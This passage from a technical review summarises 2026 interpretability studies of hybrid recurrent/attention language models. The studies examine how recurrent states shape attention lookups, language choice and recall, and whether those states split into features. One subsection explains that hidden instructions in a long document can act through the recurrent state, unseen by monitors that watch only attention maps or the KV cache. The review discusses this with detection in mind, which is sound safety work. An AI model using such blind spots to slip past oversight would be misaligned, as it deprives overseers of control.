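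The experiment also doesn't show which layers worked out that Alice owns the ball. In each of the five sequential hybrids, the key became much easier for a probe to read at an attention layer. Attention may therefore look up Alice from the ball as well as the garden from Alice, with recurrent layers carrying the name between the two lookups. But some of the chosen recurrent layers come before the attention layer where the key first becomes readable, and could help form that layer's query.

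Recurrent layers can also supply the key a second time, as they do in Nemotron 3 Nano. Attention layer 33 converts most of the key, and the key effect then falls. The effect grows again, mainly at recurrent layer 37, before attention layer 42 converts more of the key. Kale and colleagues first weakened the key before layer 33 so that any later contribution would be visible. Replacing layer 37's output then removed 64 percent of the remaining effect at layer 42, while replacing a nearby recurrent layer's output removed none. Restoring layer 37's original output recovered 57 percent of the loss.

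### The heads that read the key

Kale and colleagues measured how much of the reading eight heads can do. They selected the heads using separate examples, recorded how the heads' outputs changed under the transplant, and added only those changes to an otherwise untouched recipient. This reproduced almost the full key effect in Nemotron-H, 93 to 96 percent of it in Nemotron 3 Nano, and 69 to 75 percent in Granite. In every model, the selected heads reproduced more of the effect than any random set of eight tested.

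To produce "garden", the heads have to read the recipient's facts with the transplanted key, rather than pass on something they had already computed in the donor prompt. Kale and colleagues tested this by copying the whole vector but fixing the heads' outputs at their values from the donor prompt, and most of the key effect vanished.

### Comparing the two studies

Both studies find that attention layers do the lookup and that recurrent outputs at the final position influence what those layers fetch. In Granite, the only model family both studies tested, they also found that a single layer at the end of the recurrent run before attention layer 25 produces most of the effect they measured. Zeng and colleagues found that layer 23 does most of the redirecting by itself in the 1-billion-parameter model. Kale and colleagues found that layer 24 produces nearly all the effect of the three layers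 they replaced in Granite-4.0-H-Micro, which is a different size.

Zeng and colleagues redirected nearly every answer, while Kale and colleagues often changed the odds without changing the answer. The tasks probably explain much of this difference. In the dictionary task, the question names the key, the two prompts contain the same facts, and a name and a position lead to the same entry. In the two-step task, the model has to work out the key, the facts differ, and the key and the row lead to different answers. Some models also answered fewer than 85 percent of the two-step prompts correctly without any intervention.

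Neither study fills the other's gap completely. Kale and colleagues didn't run their test on Qwen3.5 or any other delta-rule model, so whether the Address block in Qwen3.5 specifies a name or a position remains untested. Nor did they test whether the key in their hybrids is in a recurrent state before the final token, as Zeng and colleagues did for the request in Qwen3.5-9B. (They did exchange the states of the recurrent layers after the last attention layer, which is a separate question.)

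### What the reader's attention map leaves out

In the dictionary task, the reader's attention map clearly and correctly shows that this layer fetched "wood" from the entry "mango=wood". But the map doesn't show how the layer came to look for "mango", because the word to look up arrived through the states of three recurrent layers, which have no attention maps. After a transplant, the map is almost as clear, with 0.78 of the weight on "banana", even though the question in the prompt is still about "ginger".

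An attention map in a transformer also doesn't show how the query arose, but a researcher can search the maps of earlier layers for a head that brought "mango" from the question to the final position. In a hybrid, a recurrent layer may have done this instead. A large hidden-attention weight on the key in the question would be a good reason to try a transplant, but it wouldn't show how the recurrent layer's own query arose.

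Even a complete set of attention maps for the donor prompt about the ball would not show whether a head finds Alice's fact by her name or by its position. The fact is in row 14, so a head that matches on Alice's name and a head that matches on row 14 would put their weight on the same tokens. Telling them apart requires a second prompt in which Alice's fact is in a different row.

### Beyond generated lists

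In both studies of hybrids, the answer is a word or number that appears in the prompt, in a fact with a fixed form, and neither study used ordinary documents. When Kale and colleagues added filler sentences after every fact, replaced the numbers with colours, or used a different layout, the key effect in Nemotron-H remained larger than the position effect. Gur-Arieh and colleagues went further with transformers by interleaving the facts with open-ended text, and their account still predicted the models' answers.

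Answering real questions often requires more than finding an entry. In *Balancing Memory Pathways*, Lee, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.5-4B on question answering with contexts averaging 84,000 tokens. When they reset the recurrent states between the context and the question, so that only attention could carry information from one to the other, accuracy fell from 30.2 to 20.2 percent. When they instead kept the states and blocked attention from the question to the context, accuracy fell to 5.1 percent.

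The reset removes what the recurrent layers had carried over from the context, but they can still form a query because they still process the question. The loss in accuracy depended on the type of question. The model kept 63 percent of its accuracy when the answer appeared word for word in the context, but only 46 percent when it did not. It kept 60 percent on questions that needed one piece of evidence and 50 percent on those that needed several. A sudden reset may also do some damage because training included no such resets, but this alone would not obviously affect inferred answers more than copied ones. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that on real documents the recurrent layers supply attention with a query and also contribute information from the text, which a test with eight dictionary entries would not reveal.

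## What does the recurrent state hold, and can it be queried without attention?

In the lookups described so far, the recurrent state helps form the query and an attention layer fetches the answer. The state also carries other information from the earlier text, and two 2026 studies tested what a model can do with it. Afendulev and colleagues found that the state alone can set the language and style of a reply but can't supply a specific item from a list. Kale and colleagues found that in some hybrids, recurrent layers after the last attention layer look up a fact in their own state. These results seem to conflict, but the studies used different models and measured different things.

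### Keeping only the cache or only the state

A hybrid carries a text forward in two stores, the KV cache of its attention layers and the recurrent state of its other layers. In an intervention called split-prefill, Afendulev and colleagues let the model read a context as usual and then kept only one of the two stores. The model next read a question and answered it with all its layers working. Anything it still got right must have come through the store that they kept. (They treated the short convolution's window of recent inputs as part of the state.)

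Dropping the recurrent state does not fully separate the recurrent layers' contribution from that of attention. The keys and values in the cache are computed from a residual stream to which recurrent layers had already written, so they still reflect what those layers computed while the model processed the context.

In two of the four tasks, the model had to retrieve a specific item, either the value under a key in a dictionary of 15 to 30 entries or the item at a given position in a list of 4 to 10. In the third, the context contained an instruction to answer only in one of 18 languages, and the question was in English. In the fourth, the context described a persona such as a pirate or a samurai, and a separate language model judged whether the reply to a neutral question fit the persona. The table gives the scores in percent.

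| Task | Qwen3.5-4B, both stores | Cache only | State only | Falcon-H1-3B, both stores | Cache only | State only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value for a key | 100 | 89 | 0 | 100 | 64 | 0 |
| Item at a position | 100 | 98 | 0 | 96 | 83 | 0 |
| Requested language | 97 | 1 | 70 | 94 | 1 | 79 |
| Persona | 69 | 14 | 49 | 71 | 6 | 28 |

With only the cache, the models kept 64 to 98 percent of their full accuracy on the two lookup tasks but almost never answered in the requested language. When they had only the state, they usually used the right language but found no items in 600 attempts per task.

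A score of exactly zero can indicate a software fault. Much of the public code for hybrids uses a restored state only when the model reads one token at a time. If the question is fed in all at once, the code silently ignores the state, and the test measures a model with no context. Afendulev and colleagues found this fault in one model, where restoring the state changed the output scores by 0.0000. When they fed in the question token by token, the largest change was 12.1. They ran this check on every model before recording results.

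Zero accuracy is also below chance, since picking at random from a list of at most ten items would be right at least one time in ten. The models with only the state therefore can't have been choosing among the listed items. Either they had lost the items or they were not treating the question as one about the list.

The results for lookups were nearly the same in seven other models, including Kimi Linear and OLMo-Hybrid. The best score with only the state was 2 percent, on list positions in Falcon-H1-34B. The division between state and cache was also clear for language and persona in the three Qwen3.5 models, but in Falcon-H1 it weakened with size. With only the state, accuracy on the requested language fell from 79 percent in the 3-billion-parameter model to 61 percent at 7 billion and 41 percent at 34 billion. With only the cache, it rose from 1 to 5 and then 25 percent. For persona, accuracy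 in both larger Falcon models was higher with only the cache than with only the state (29 percent against 25, and 33 against 18). So the claim that the state controls how a model replies holds well for most of these hybrids but only partly for the largest Falcon.

### Pairing the cache of one context with the state of another

The second intervention, state-swap, keeps both the cache and the state but takes them from different contexts. Afendulev and colleagues wrote two contexts, each with its own dictionary and an instruction about which language to answer in. Suppose context A stores one value under a key and asks for French, while context B stores a different value under the same key and asks for German. When they gave the model the cache from A and the state from B and asked for the value, it replied in German with the value from A.

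In Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B, the answer's value came from the cache and its language matched the state in at least 99 percent of cases. In Falcon-H1-34B, the value always came from the cache, but the language matched the state in only 71 to 72 percent of cases.

Another test separated reporting an instruction from following it. After an instruction to answer only in a certain language, the researchers asked the model in English which language to use. With only the cache, Qwen3.5-9B gave the language's English name, such as "French", 90 percent of the time and its name in the language itself, such as "Français", 5 percent of the time. With only the state, these figures were 10 and 95 percent. The cache therefore held the instruction in a form the model could report but didn't act on. Falcon-H1-3B did not show this pattern. With only the state, it gave the name in the requested language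 just 10 percent of the time, although it had followed most language instructions in the larger test.

The reply "Français" correctly names one language out of 20, but it doesn't show whether the model retrieved the instruction from its state. A model that had already switched to French would probably say "Français" when asked about its language, even without retrieving the instruction.

### False recognition of "sleep" and "sunlight"

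Even if the state doesn't supply individual items, it may still hold a rougher record of what the text was about. Afendulev and colleagues tested this with a method that psychologists use to produce false memories in people. The context lists words such as "bed", "pillow", "dream" and "snore", but not "sleep", and the model is asked whether the exact word "sleep" was in the list. The table shows how often each model answered yes, in percent.

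| Model | Related absent word, cache only | Related absent word, state only | Unrelated absent word, state only | Word in the list, state only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0 | 87 | 10 | 98 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1 | 89 | 1 | 93 |
| Falcon-H1-3B | 5 | 45 | 0 | 72 |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 60 | 99 | 18 | 99 |

With only the state, the two Qwen models answered yes to "sleep", a related word that was not in the list, almost as often as to words that were, but rarely to unrelated words. They kept the topic but lost most of the information about which words appeared. The result for Falcon-H1-7B is harder to interpret, because with only the cache it also answered yes to 56 percent of unrelated words. The effect was much smaller in Qwen3.5-27B, which answered yes to 29 percent of related absent words with either the state or the cache alone.

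A second test used lists that contained both parts of a compound word but not the compound, such as "sunflower" and "moonlight" for "sunlight". With only the state, Qwen3.5-4B wrongly recognised the compound 32 percent of the time. The rate was 18 percent when only the first part was in the list, 5 percent when only the second part was, and 10 percent when neither was. If each part simply added its own effect, the rate with both would be about 13 percent ($10+8-5$). Afendulev and colleagues conclude that the state keeps features of the words but not which ones belong together. The evidence is weaker than for "sleep". In Qwen3.5-27B, one part alone caused false recognition as often as both did. And Qwen3.5-4B recognised a compound that was in the list 53 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for one that wasn't, so the state had kept some information about the combination.

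Afendulev and colleagues limit their claims to what each store contributes when a model answers, and they did not train probes to find out what else the stores contain. They point out that a model does not normally have one store full and the other empty, so part of each collapse could come from the mismatch. State-swap is less open to this objection because both stores come from real contexts. But they used it only to test dictionary values and language, so the persona and false-recognition results still depend on emptying a store.

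### Exchanging two facts after the last attention layer

Kale and colleagues tested the state in hybrids with two to eight recurrent layers after the last attention layer. These layers can't pass a query on to attention, so any fact they look up must come from their own states. The researchers replaced those states with ones from a different prompt and recorded how the answer changed.

They used their story about Alice and the ball, and built two other prompts to supply the states:

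| | Test prompt | Control memory | Exchanged memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice is in the | garden | garden | kitchen |
| Bob is in the | kitchen | kitchen | garden |
| Carol is in the | hall | hall | hall |
| Question | Where is the ball (Alice's)? | Where is the cup (Carol's)? | Where is the cup (Carol's)? |
| Correct answer | garden | hall | hall |

The researchers ran the model on the test prompt twice. At the final token, they replaced the memory in the recurrent layers after the last attention layer with the control memory in one run and the exchanged memory in the other. Everything else, including the KV cache, the convolution windows and the vector entering those layers, came from the test prompt. If the layers look up Alice's location, the exchanged memory should favour "kitchen". If they only repeat the answer to the question in the memory prompt, both memories should favour "hall".

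A simplified calculation shows what the exchange can detect. Let $w_A$ and $w_B$ be the hidden-attention weights with which the final token reads Alice's and Bob's facts, and suppose that these weights and the value vectors for the two places are the same in both memories. The control memory then contributes $w_Av_{\text{garden}}+w_Bv_{\text{kitchen}}$ and the exchanged memory contributes $w_Av_{\text{kitchen}}+w_Bv_{\text{garden}}$. The difference is

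$$(w_A-w_B)(v_{\text{kitchen}}-v_{\text{garden}}).$$

Both memories come from prompts with the same words, so exchanging them would change nothing if the state recorded only which words had occurred. The answer can move towards "kitchen" only if the layer reads Alice's fact more strongly than Bob's.

The next table shows the average factor by which the exchange multiplied the odds of "kitchen" against each of the other two places, over 200 stories per model. The last column shows the share of stories in which the odds of "kitchen" rose against both places.

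| Model | Recurrent layers after last attention | Odds against "hall" | Odds against "garden" | Gained on both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H-8B | 5 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 100 |
| Granite-4.0-H-Small | 4 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 99 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 8 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 99 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 4 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 91 |
| Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2 | 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 27 |
| Nemotron-H-47B | 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 27 |
| RecurrentGemma-9B | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 40 |

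The exchange had an effect in four of the seven hybrids. It rarely changed the model's first choice, because the last attention layer had already put "garden" well ahead. When Kale and colleagues left out what that layer adds at the final token, exchanging the memory made "kitchen" the top answer in more of the stories. The share rose most in Nemotron-H-8B, by 22 percentage points, and by half as much in Granite-4.0-H-Small. The rise was only 4.4 points for Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 and 1.4 points for Nemotron 3 Nano.

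### Checking that the layers look up Alice

Decay could also make $w_A$ and $w_B$ differ, because one fact came later in the prompt. To check for general effects of this kind, Kale and colleagues swapped two places that the question didn't ask about. In Nemotron-H-8B this changed the odds by a factor of only 1.06. The control memory's own answer, "hall", gained slightly in Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 but not in the other three models. The results in the table exclude this gain, because they compare two memories with the same question and answer.

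The layers might still be retrieving whatever place is in Alice's row of the prompt, regardless of her name. To test this, the researchers moved the facts to different rows in the exchanged memory, putting Alice's new place in another person's row and a third place in her old row. The odds of Alice's new place against the place in her old row rose by a factor of 1.9 in Nemotron-H-8B and 1.4 in Granite-4.0-H-Small. The name had a stronger effect than the row in 98 percent of stories in both models, although the place in her old row also became slightly more likely relative to the test prompt's answer.

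The state here works much like the associative memory in the linear attention formulas. The query is the name the model worked out, and the value is a place.

It is unsurprising that RecurrentGemma doesn't show the effect, because its state has no keys to match. The other two models that don't show it, Nemotron-H-47B and Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, are harder to explain, because both use Mamba-2 and answered more than 85 percent of the prompts correctly. NVIDIA made Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 by shrinking the 12-billion-parameter model and training the result to imitate it, yet only the smaller model shows the effect. Neither the type of layer nor the original training data can account for this difference.

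The kind of fact matters as well. When room numbers replaced places, Nemotron-H-8B answered more of the prompts correctly, but exchanging two numbers in its states had no effect on the answer. Length probably doesn't explain this. Each number took three tokens and each place only one, but switching to single-token numbers hardly changed the result, and number words such as "seven" raised the odds by only about 4 percent. Exchanging room numbers did have an effect in Granite-4.0-H-Small, by a factor of about 1.07. Kale and colleagues leave open why places work so much better.

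### How far the two findings conflict

The two studies tested a model in common only in experiments that did not involve exchanging states. The lookup that Kale and colleagues found is in layers that come after all the attention, so it can't exist in either of the models that Afendulev and colleagues studied most closely. In Qwen3.5, the last layer in each group of four is an attention layer, so no recurrent layer follows the final attention layer. In Falcon-H1, every layer contains attention.

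They also measured different things. Split-prefill counts an answer only if the model writes the correct item, whereas the memory exchange detects a change in the odds even if the answer stays the same. If attention makes "garden" 55 times as likely as "kitchen", an exchange that multiplies the odds of "kitchen" by 2.7 still leaves "garden" about 20 times as likely. The written answer would then show no sign of a lookup in the state. Similarly, the value always followed the cache in state-swap, but the state may have slightly favoured the other context's value without changing the reply.

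The two experiments also put the model in different conditions. In split-prefill with only the state, the attention layers have nothing from the context to read, and what they add to the residual stream may interfere with later layers. Kale and colleagues left the cache in place and substituted a state the same model had produced from a closely matched prompt. A small preference stored in the state is more likely to survive this substitution than split-prefill.

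The studies disagree about whether the state keeps track of which things belong together. Afendulev and colleagues infer from the "sunlight" errors that it loses this information, and say that the state does not function as an addressable memory. In four hybrids, the memory exchange shows that the state does keep it, since the only relevant difference between the two memories was who was in which place. The general statement Afendulev and colleagues make about hybrids is therefore too strong, though it still describes well what the models they tested could write from the state alone.

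However, the memory exchange doesn't show that a hybrid could answer questions from its state without attention. The recurrent layers after the last attention layer also contribute little to normal answers. When Kale and colleagues replaced those layers' outputs at the final token of ordinary prompts with average values, Nemotron-H-8B's accuracy fell only from 69.8 to 67.3 percent. The same replacement in five earlier recurrent layers lowered accuracy by 7.6 points.

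A direct test of the disagreement would be to run split-prefill on Nemotron-H-8B with place names and record the model's odds for each place as well as its written answers. If the odds of the right place rose relative to the others when the model had only the state, the zeros in the first study would partly reflect how that study scored the answers.

### Which words recurrent layers help to predict

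Both studies used short, artificial contexts. Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, looked at ordinary text instead. They ran OLMo 3 and OLMo-Hybrid, two 7-billion-parameter models that Ai2 trained on closely matched data, on books, news, scientific papers, code and web pages, and compared the probabilities the two models gave to each token that actually came next.

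The hybrid predicted most kinds of token better than the transformer did. Its probability for the right token was on average 3.9 percent higher on content words, such as nouns and verbs, and 2.4 percent higher on function words, such as "of" and "the". Its advantage was smaller on closing brackets than on opening ones, and it nearly disappeared where the text repeated a long sequence from earlier. A model can predict a closing bracket or a repeated phrase by finding the earlier text, which attention does well, while predicting a new noun depends more on what has happened so far.

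Li and Merrill connect this to a theoretical strength of some recurrent layers, which is to apply a sequence of changes in order. Consider a program that swaps the values of two variables. In the delta rule, the layer multiplies its old state by $I-bkk^\top$. The variant in OLMo-Hybrid allows this matrix to have negative eigenvalues, which requires $b$ to be larger than 1. With $b=2$ and $k=(1,-1)/\sqrt2$,

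$$I-2kk^\top=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

If the first row of the state holds one variable's value and the second row holds the other's, this single update swaps them. A recurrent layer can repeat such updates for as long as the text continues. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can't follow arbitrarily long sequences of the hardest kinds of update, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

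In controlled tests at distances of 32 to 1,024 tokens, the hybrid was better at choosing the pronoun for a person with a given role and which of two people had a given attribute. The transformer was better at predicting closing brackets and tags at every distance. On the attribute test, the transformer fell below chance at intermediate distances, which suggests that something in the prompts biased it toward the wrong answer, so the size of the hybrid's lead on that test may not mean much.

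These tests don't show that the advantage comes from the state. OLMo-Hybrid also has attention layers, and Li and Merrill say they did not trace the effect to particular layers. Bandarkar and colleagues point out that OLMo 3 uses sliding-window attention in three out of four layers, so the comparison is not with a transformer that attends to the whole text in every layer.

Smaller models provide better evidence about recurrence, because one of them had no attention. Li and Merrill compared a transformer, a hybrid and a purely recurrent model with 1 billion parameters each. The recurrent model and the transformer were about equally good over all tokens. With repeated phrases excluded, the recurrent model beat the transformer on the kinds of content word where the larger hybrid had done best. On tokens that completed a repeated sequence of five, it gave the right token a probability about 10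 to 18 percent lower than the two models with attention did. So recurrence alone can produce the advantage on new content words, but copying from earlier text suffers without attention. This fits the split-prefill results, though it doesn't show what the states contain.

### Translations in hybrid models

The state strongly influences which language a model replies in, so hybrids might process different languages in an unusual way. Bandarkar and colleagues tested this on sentences translated from English into 13 other languages. At each layer, they scored how similar the residual-stream vectors for all the tokens of the English sentence were to those for all the tokens of its translation.

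In ordinary transformers the score rises smoothly towards the middle layers and falls near the end, which agrees with earlier findings that these models represent meaning in a shared form in their middle layers. In hybrids the score changes abruptly around the attention layers, usually most at the first one. Two models that combine full attention with sliding-window attention showed no such jumps, so having only a few full-attention layers isn't enough to cause them, and recurrence seems to matter.

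The role of the first attention layer is less clear. The vector it adds is unusually similar across languages in Qwen3.5, OLMo-Hybrid and Granite, but unusually different in Ring-mini-linear and the related Ling-2.6-flash. For most languages, three of the four hybrids also had representations that were less similar across languages than those of their non-hybrid counterparts, but they did not score consistently worse on multilingual benchmarks. Bandarkar and colleagues leave the mechanism open.

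In their training experiments, the layer orders that began with attention reached the standard order's final loss with about 40 percent of the training text. The gains were largest in Telugu, Malayalam, Tamil, Burmese and Khmer, where perplexity fell by 3 to 13 percent, compared with about 1 percent in the median language. All five use non-Latin scripts, which tokenizers often split into many small pieces. An early attention layer may help join these pieces into words.

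Neither this study nor the state-swap study supports the conclusion that the recurrent state holds the language while attention handles the meaning. Bandarkar and colleagues measured the residual stream rather than the recurrent state, and they studied how models process sentences, not what determines the language of a reply.

The study also found that the full-attention layers in hybrids give a larger share of their attention to recent tokens than attention layers in non-hybrid models do. They may still use as much information from distant tokens, since recurrent layers may already have carried it to nearby positions.

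### What a monitor of attention would miss

A developer who monitors only a hybrid model's attention maps and KV cache can miss the effect of an instruction hidden in a long document, because the document can also influence later tokens through the recurrent state. Qwen3.5-4B still followed 70 percent of the instructions about language with the whole context removed from the cache. An instruction may therefore affect the model even when later tokens don't attend to it, and deleting its entries from the cache may not remove that effect.

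The monitor could also raise false alarms. Qwen3.5-9B could name the requested language from the cache alone but answered in English, so strong attention to an instruction doesn't show that the model will follow it. In hybrids like Nemotron-H-8B, the monitor would also miss any change to the answer made by recurrent layers after the last attention layer, although such changes rarely alter the model's first choice.

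The recurrent route is difficult to check afterwards. *LinearKV* (2026), a paper on reusing stored memory in hybrids, explains that the software doesn't store earlier recurrent states because the model needs only the final one to continue after reading its prompt. To compute hidden attention, a monitor would have to save each token's key and decay while the model reads the text, or run the model on the text again.

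A monitor could instead read the residual stream after the recurrent layers, where their output joins that of attention. This would cover both routes but would not by itself identify which part of the document was responsible. To find out, the developer could run the model on the document with and without the suspected instruction, then exchange the recurrent states between the two runs and compare the replies. Neither Afendulev and colleagues nor Kale and colleagues tested a monitor, and their contexts contained harmless instructions and facts, stated openly.

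## Can the recurrent state be broken down into readable features?

The swaps in the previous section replaced a whole recurrent state at once, so they can't show which part of the state held the language or the fact. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to split a residual stream activation into a few learned features. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) adapted this method to recurrent states and tested whether one learned feature could replace what the layer writes at one token. In two small models, using the feature usually worked better than writing nothing. In several other models it did no better than chance, and each training run produced almost entirely different features.

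### Features with the shape of a write

A recurrent layer writes a matrix, $k_tv_t^\top$, which later tokens read with a query. A residual-stream feature is a vector, so it doesn't have the right shape to replace that matrix.

One could flatten the state into a vector and train an ordinary autoencoder on it. In Qwen3.5-0.8B each head has a 128-by-128 state, so each feature would be a table of 16,384 numbers. Most such tables are not the product of one key and one value, so a single write could not produce them. The 2-by-2 identity matrix takes two writes, and a 128-by-128 feature can combine up to 128. Replacing one write with such a feature would therefore change several things at once.

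WriteSAE restricts every feature to the form $c_id_i^\top$, where $c_i$ takes the place of a key and $d_i$ the place of a value. This is called a rank-1 matrix, and it needs only 256 numbers. Training minimises

$$\Big\|(S_t-M)-\sum_{i\in\text{top }32}z_i\,c_id_i^\top\Big\|^2,$$

where $M$ is the average state and $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$. Only the 32 largest activations count, and an extra term revives features that have stopped being used. Young trained these autoencoders on 5,000 passages of web text, with 2,048 features for each head. In the head that Young studied most, in layer 9, only 316 features were ever active on new text.

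The training target is the whole state, accumulated over many tokens, and the objective does not reward a feature for resembling a single write. Young measured the resemblance afterwards as a cosine, which is 1 for matrices that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The features fell into two groups, 222 "registers" with an average cosine of 0.26 with the writes at the positions where they were active, and 94 "bundles" with a cosine close to 0. Even 0.26 is a loose match, because a matrix with that cosine, scaled as well as possible, accounts for only about 7 percent of the write's squared size.

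### Replacing one write

To test a feature, Young picked a position where it was the most active feature, replaced the layer's write to the state with $z_i\,c_id_i^\top$ and ran the rest of the model. The score is the KL divergence between the altered and original predictions for the next token, which is 0 if they are identical. For comparison, Young also ran the model with the write deleted, and again with the write replaced by a random feature at the same activation. The table gives the median divergence for one head in each of three layers.

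| Layer | Learned feature | Write deleted | Random feature | Learned feature beats deletion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 | 93.9 |
| 9 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 | 91.2 |
| 17 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 | 92.3 |

The learned feature beat deletion at 92.4 percent of all 4,851 positions. For other heads in layer 9, the figure ranged from 82.6 to 93.2 percent. In Mamba-2-370M, it was 88.1 percent of 2,500 positions. Random features did worse than deletion, so the direction of the learned feature matters.

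But beating deletion is a weak test. A divergence of 2 would result if the probability the model gave a token rose from 14 percent to 100 percent, so the replacements in layers 1 and 17 still changed the predictions a great deal. In layer 9, a typical feature changed the model's most likely next token about 40 percent of the time, compared with 63 to 70 percent for deletion. The test also counts every win equally, whatever the margin. One bundle beat deletion at about 93 percent of positions with its usual small activation, but when Young scaled it up to the size of the original write, it caused about 13 times as much divergence as deletion.

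The bundles scored 89.0 percent overall and the registers 91.4 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The bundles hardly resemble the writes they replace, so resemblance can't explain their success.

A control experiment suggests a different explanation. Young trained an ordinary autoencoder on the flattened state, took the strongest rank-1 component of its reconstruction and scaled it to the size of the write. The result beat deletion at 91.36 percent of positions in layer 9, compared with 91.25 percent for WriteSAE. Young attributes this to decay, which leaves the state dominated by one direction that both methods find. If so, passing the test in this model doesn't require features that correspond to separate pieces of content. In Mamba-2, WriteSAE did better than the control, at 82.9 percent compared with 76.3 percent.

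Young also deleted the write wherever a register was active, across 20 passages. This raised the model's error by only 0.005 bits per token, while random writes of the same size raised it by 0.226. The result suggests that the model hardly needs those writes, which is hard to reconcile with the large changes the table shows from deleting just one.

### Predicting the effect on the next token

Young also derived a formula for how a feature in the state changes a token's logit, the score that the softmax turns into a probability. Suppose one adds $\varepsilon\,cd^\top$ to the state after token $s$. The later keys, values and decays in this layer come from the layers below, so they stay the same. Subtracting the original state from the altered one cancels the later writes, and under the rule of Gated DeltaNet the difference follows

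$$\Delta S_u=a_u(I-b_uk_uk_u^\top)\,\Delta S_{u-1},\qquad \Delta S_s=\varepsilon\,cd^\top .$$

If $c$ is nearly at right angles to the later keys, the bracket leaves it almost unchanged and the difference only decays. Reading with the query $q_t$ then adds $\varepsilon\big(\prod a_u\big)(c^\top q_t)\,d$ to the head's output. To get from there to a logit, the formula ignores the remaining layers. Let $o_T$ be the output vector of token $T$, carried back through the layer's output matrix so that it has as many entries as $d$. Then

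$$\Delta\,\mathrm{logit}_T\approx\varepsilon\Big(\prod_{u=s+1}^{t}a_u\Big)(c^\top q_t)(d^\top o_T).$$

The three factors are the share that remains after the forget gates, the match with the later query, and the match with the token. For example, with a decay of 0.95 per token, the share remaining after 20 tokens is 0.36. If the match with the query is 0.5 and the match with the token is 4, a feature with $\varepsilon=1$ raises the logit by 0.72, which roughly doubles the token's odds.

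The condition on later keys can easily fail. In the repainted door example, the formula would still include "red", reduced only by decay, even though the delta rule has erased it.

Young reports a median $R^2$ of 0.98 for the layer-9 head, meaning that in the median case the formula accounts for 98 percent of the variation in the measured changes. Young states in the main text that the formula has no fitted parameters, but according to the appendix, Young estimated the first factor by least squares, with one number for each combination of prompt, feature and token. This number also absorbs the effects of the later layers. Because of this fitting, the $R^2$ is much weaker evidence of how well the formula would predict a new case. The fit was also good only for the tokens with the largest changes, and $R^2$ fell to about 0.05 for the token ranked 50th.

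A separate experiment was closer to a real prediction. Young used the formula to choose a direction that should raise a given token's logit, wrote it into the state at one position and compared the predicted change in the logit with the measured one. The formula got the sign right in 84.6 percent of 2,000 trials but predicted the size poorly, with a correlation of 0.16 and an $R^2$ of -0.06, slightly worse than always predicting the average.

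The formula also failed in Mamba-2 and in a larger Qwen model, where $R^2$ was again slightly below zero. Young attributes the failure in Mamba-2 to its different gates. This is puzzling, because under the Mamba-2 rule an added matrix fades by exactly the product of the decays, whatever the later keys are. The failure may come from the layers that follow, or from Young's treatment of Mamba-2's write as a diagonal matrix.

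### What the features respond to

Some registers respond to recognisable patterns in the text. One is active at punctuation next to the numerals in a list, on about 5 percent of all tokens. Another responds to fragments of a newly introduced name, and a third to the continuation of factual statements.

Young also lists the heads that read each feature most strongly, but the head listed for the name feature is in layer 5. The feature is in layer 9, so that head runs too early to read it. In at least this case, the measure must pick up something else, such as two heads responding to the same words.

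Young erased a fourth feature at 150 positions where it was active. The probability of the feature's preferred token, "space", fell by a median of 11 percent. However, that token typically ranked about 68,000th among the model's predictions, so the erasure would hardly ever change what the model writes.

### Steering through the state

In a steering experiment on Qwen3.5-0.8B, Young chose target tokens that the model initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th. For each target, Young wrote the formula's direction into the state at three consecutive positions, at three times the size of the model's own writes. The target then appeared in the next 20 tokens in all 300 trials, compared with a third of the trials without the change. Targets that the model initially ranked much lower never appeared. A weaker write worked less often, as did one twice as strong. The 300 trials used only 30 prompts,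 so they were not all independent.

This shows that one can steer the model through its recurrent state without directly editing the residual stream. It provides little evidence about the learned features, because the direction came from the model's output matrices rather than the autoencoder.

In a smaller experiment that did use learned features, Young amplified those most active at sentence boundaries in layer 9 of Qwen3.5-4B. The number of line breaks per 400 generated tokens fell from 16.8 to 11.2, while amplifying random features raised it to 19.0. Young chose the reported strength after trying four, but the result remains significant after correcting for this. At double that strength, the number fell only to 13.4. Amplifying features for proper nouns in layer 12 did not change how many capitalised words the model wrote, probably because none of those features separated proper nouns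 from other words very well.

### Failures in other models

The table shows the registers' median cosine and the replacement results for five models. Each result comes from a single head, except for the first figure in the last column.

| Model | Recurrent layer | Cosine with the layer's writes | Learned feature beats deletion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Gated DeltaNet | 0.262 | 92.4 |
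| Qwen3.5-4B | Gated DeltaNet | 0.152 | 48 |
| DeltaNet-1.3B | DeltaNet | 0.997 | 48.3 |
| RWKV-7-1.5B | RWKV-7 | 0.180 | 45.3 |
| Mamba-2-370M | Mamba-2 | 0.058 | 88.1 |

Three of the five are at or below 50 percent, as expected if the feature were no better than deletion. The result for Qwen3.5-4B matters most for using the method on large models. Its autoencoder reconstructed the state more accurately than the smaller model's did, so insufficient training is an unlikely cause. Young concludes that reconstructing a state and imitating a write are different goals and suggests training on the writes themselves.

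The cosine also falls with model size, from 0.262 at 0.8 billion parameters to 0.085 at 27 billion, but Young took these measurements in different layers, so size may not be the only reason. Across the table, a high cosine doesn't correspond to successful replacement. DeltaNet has by far the closest match, though this is based on just six features, and it fails the test. Young points out that this model has no decay, so its state reflects the whole text so far and the strongest direction may have little to do with the latest write.

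Young attributes the differences in cosine between architectures to the shape of their writes, and classifies Mamba-2's write as diagonal. But if Mamba-2 writes one key times one value, as Jiang and colleagues describe, the shape of the write can't explain why Mamba-2 has the lowest cosine in the table.

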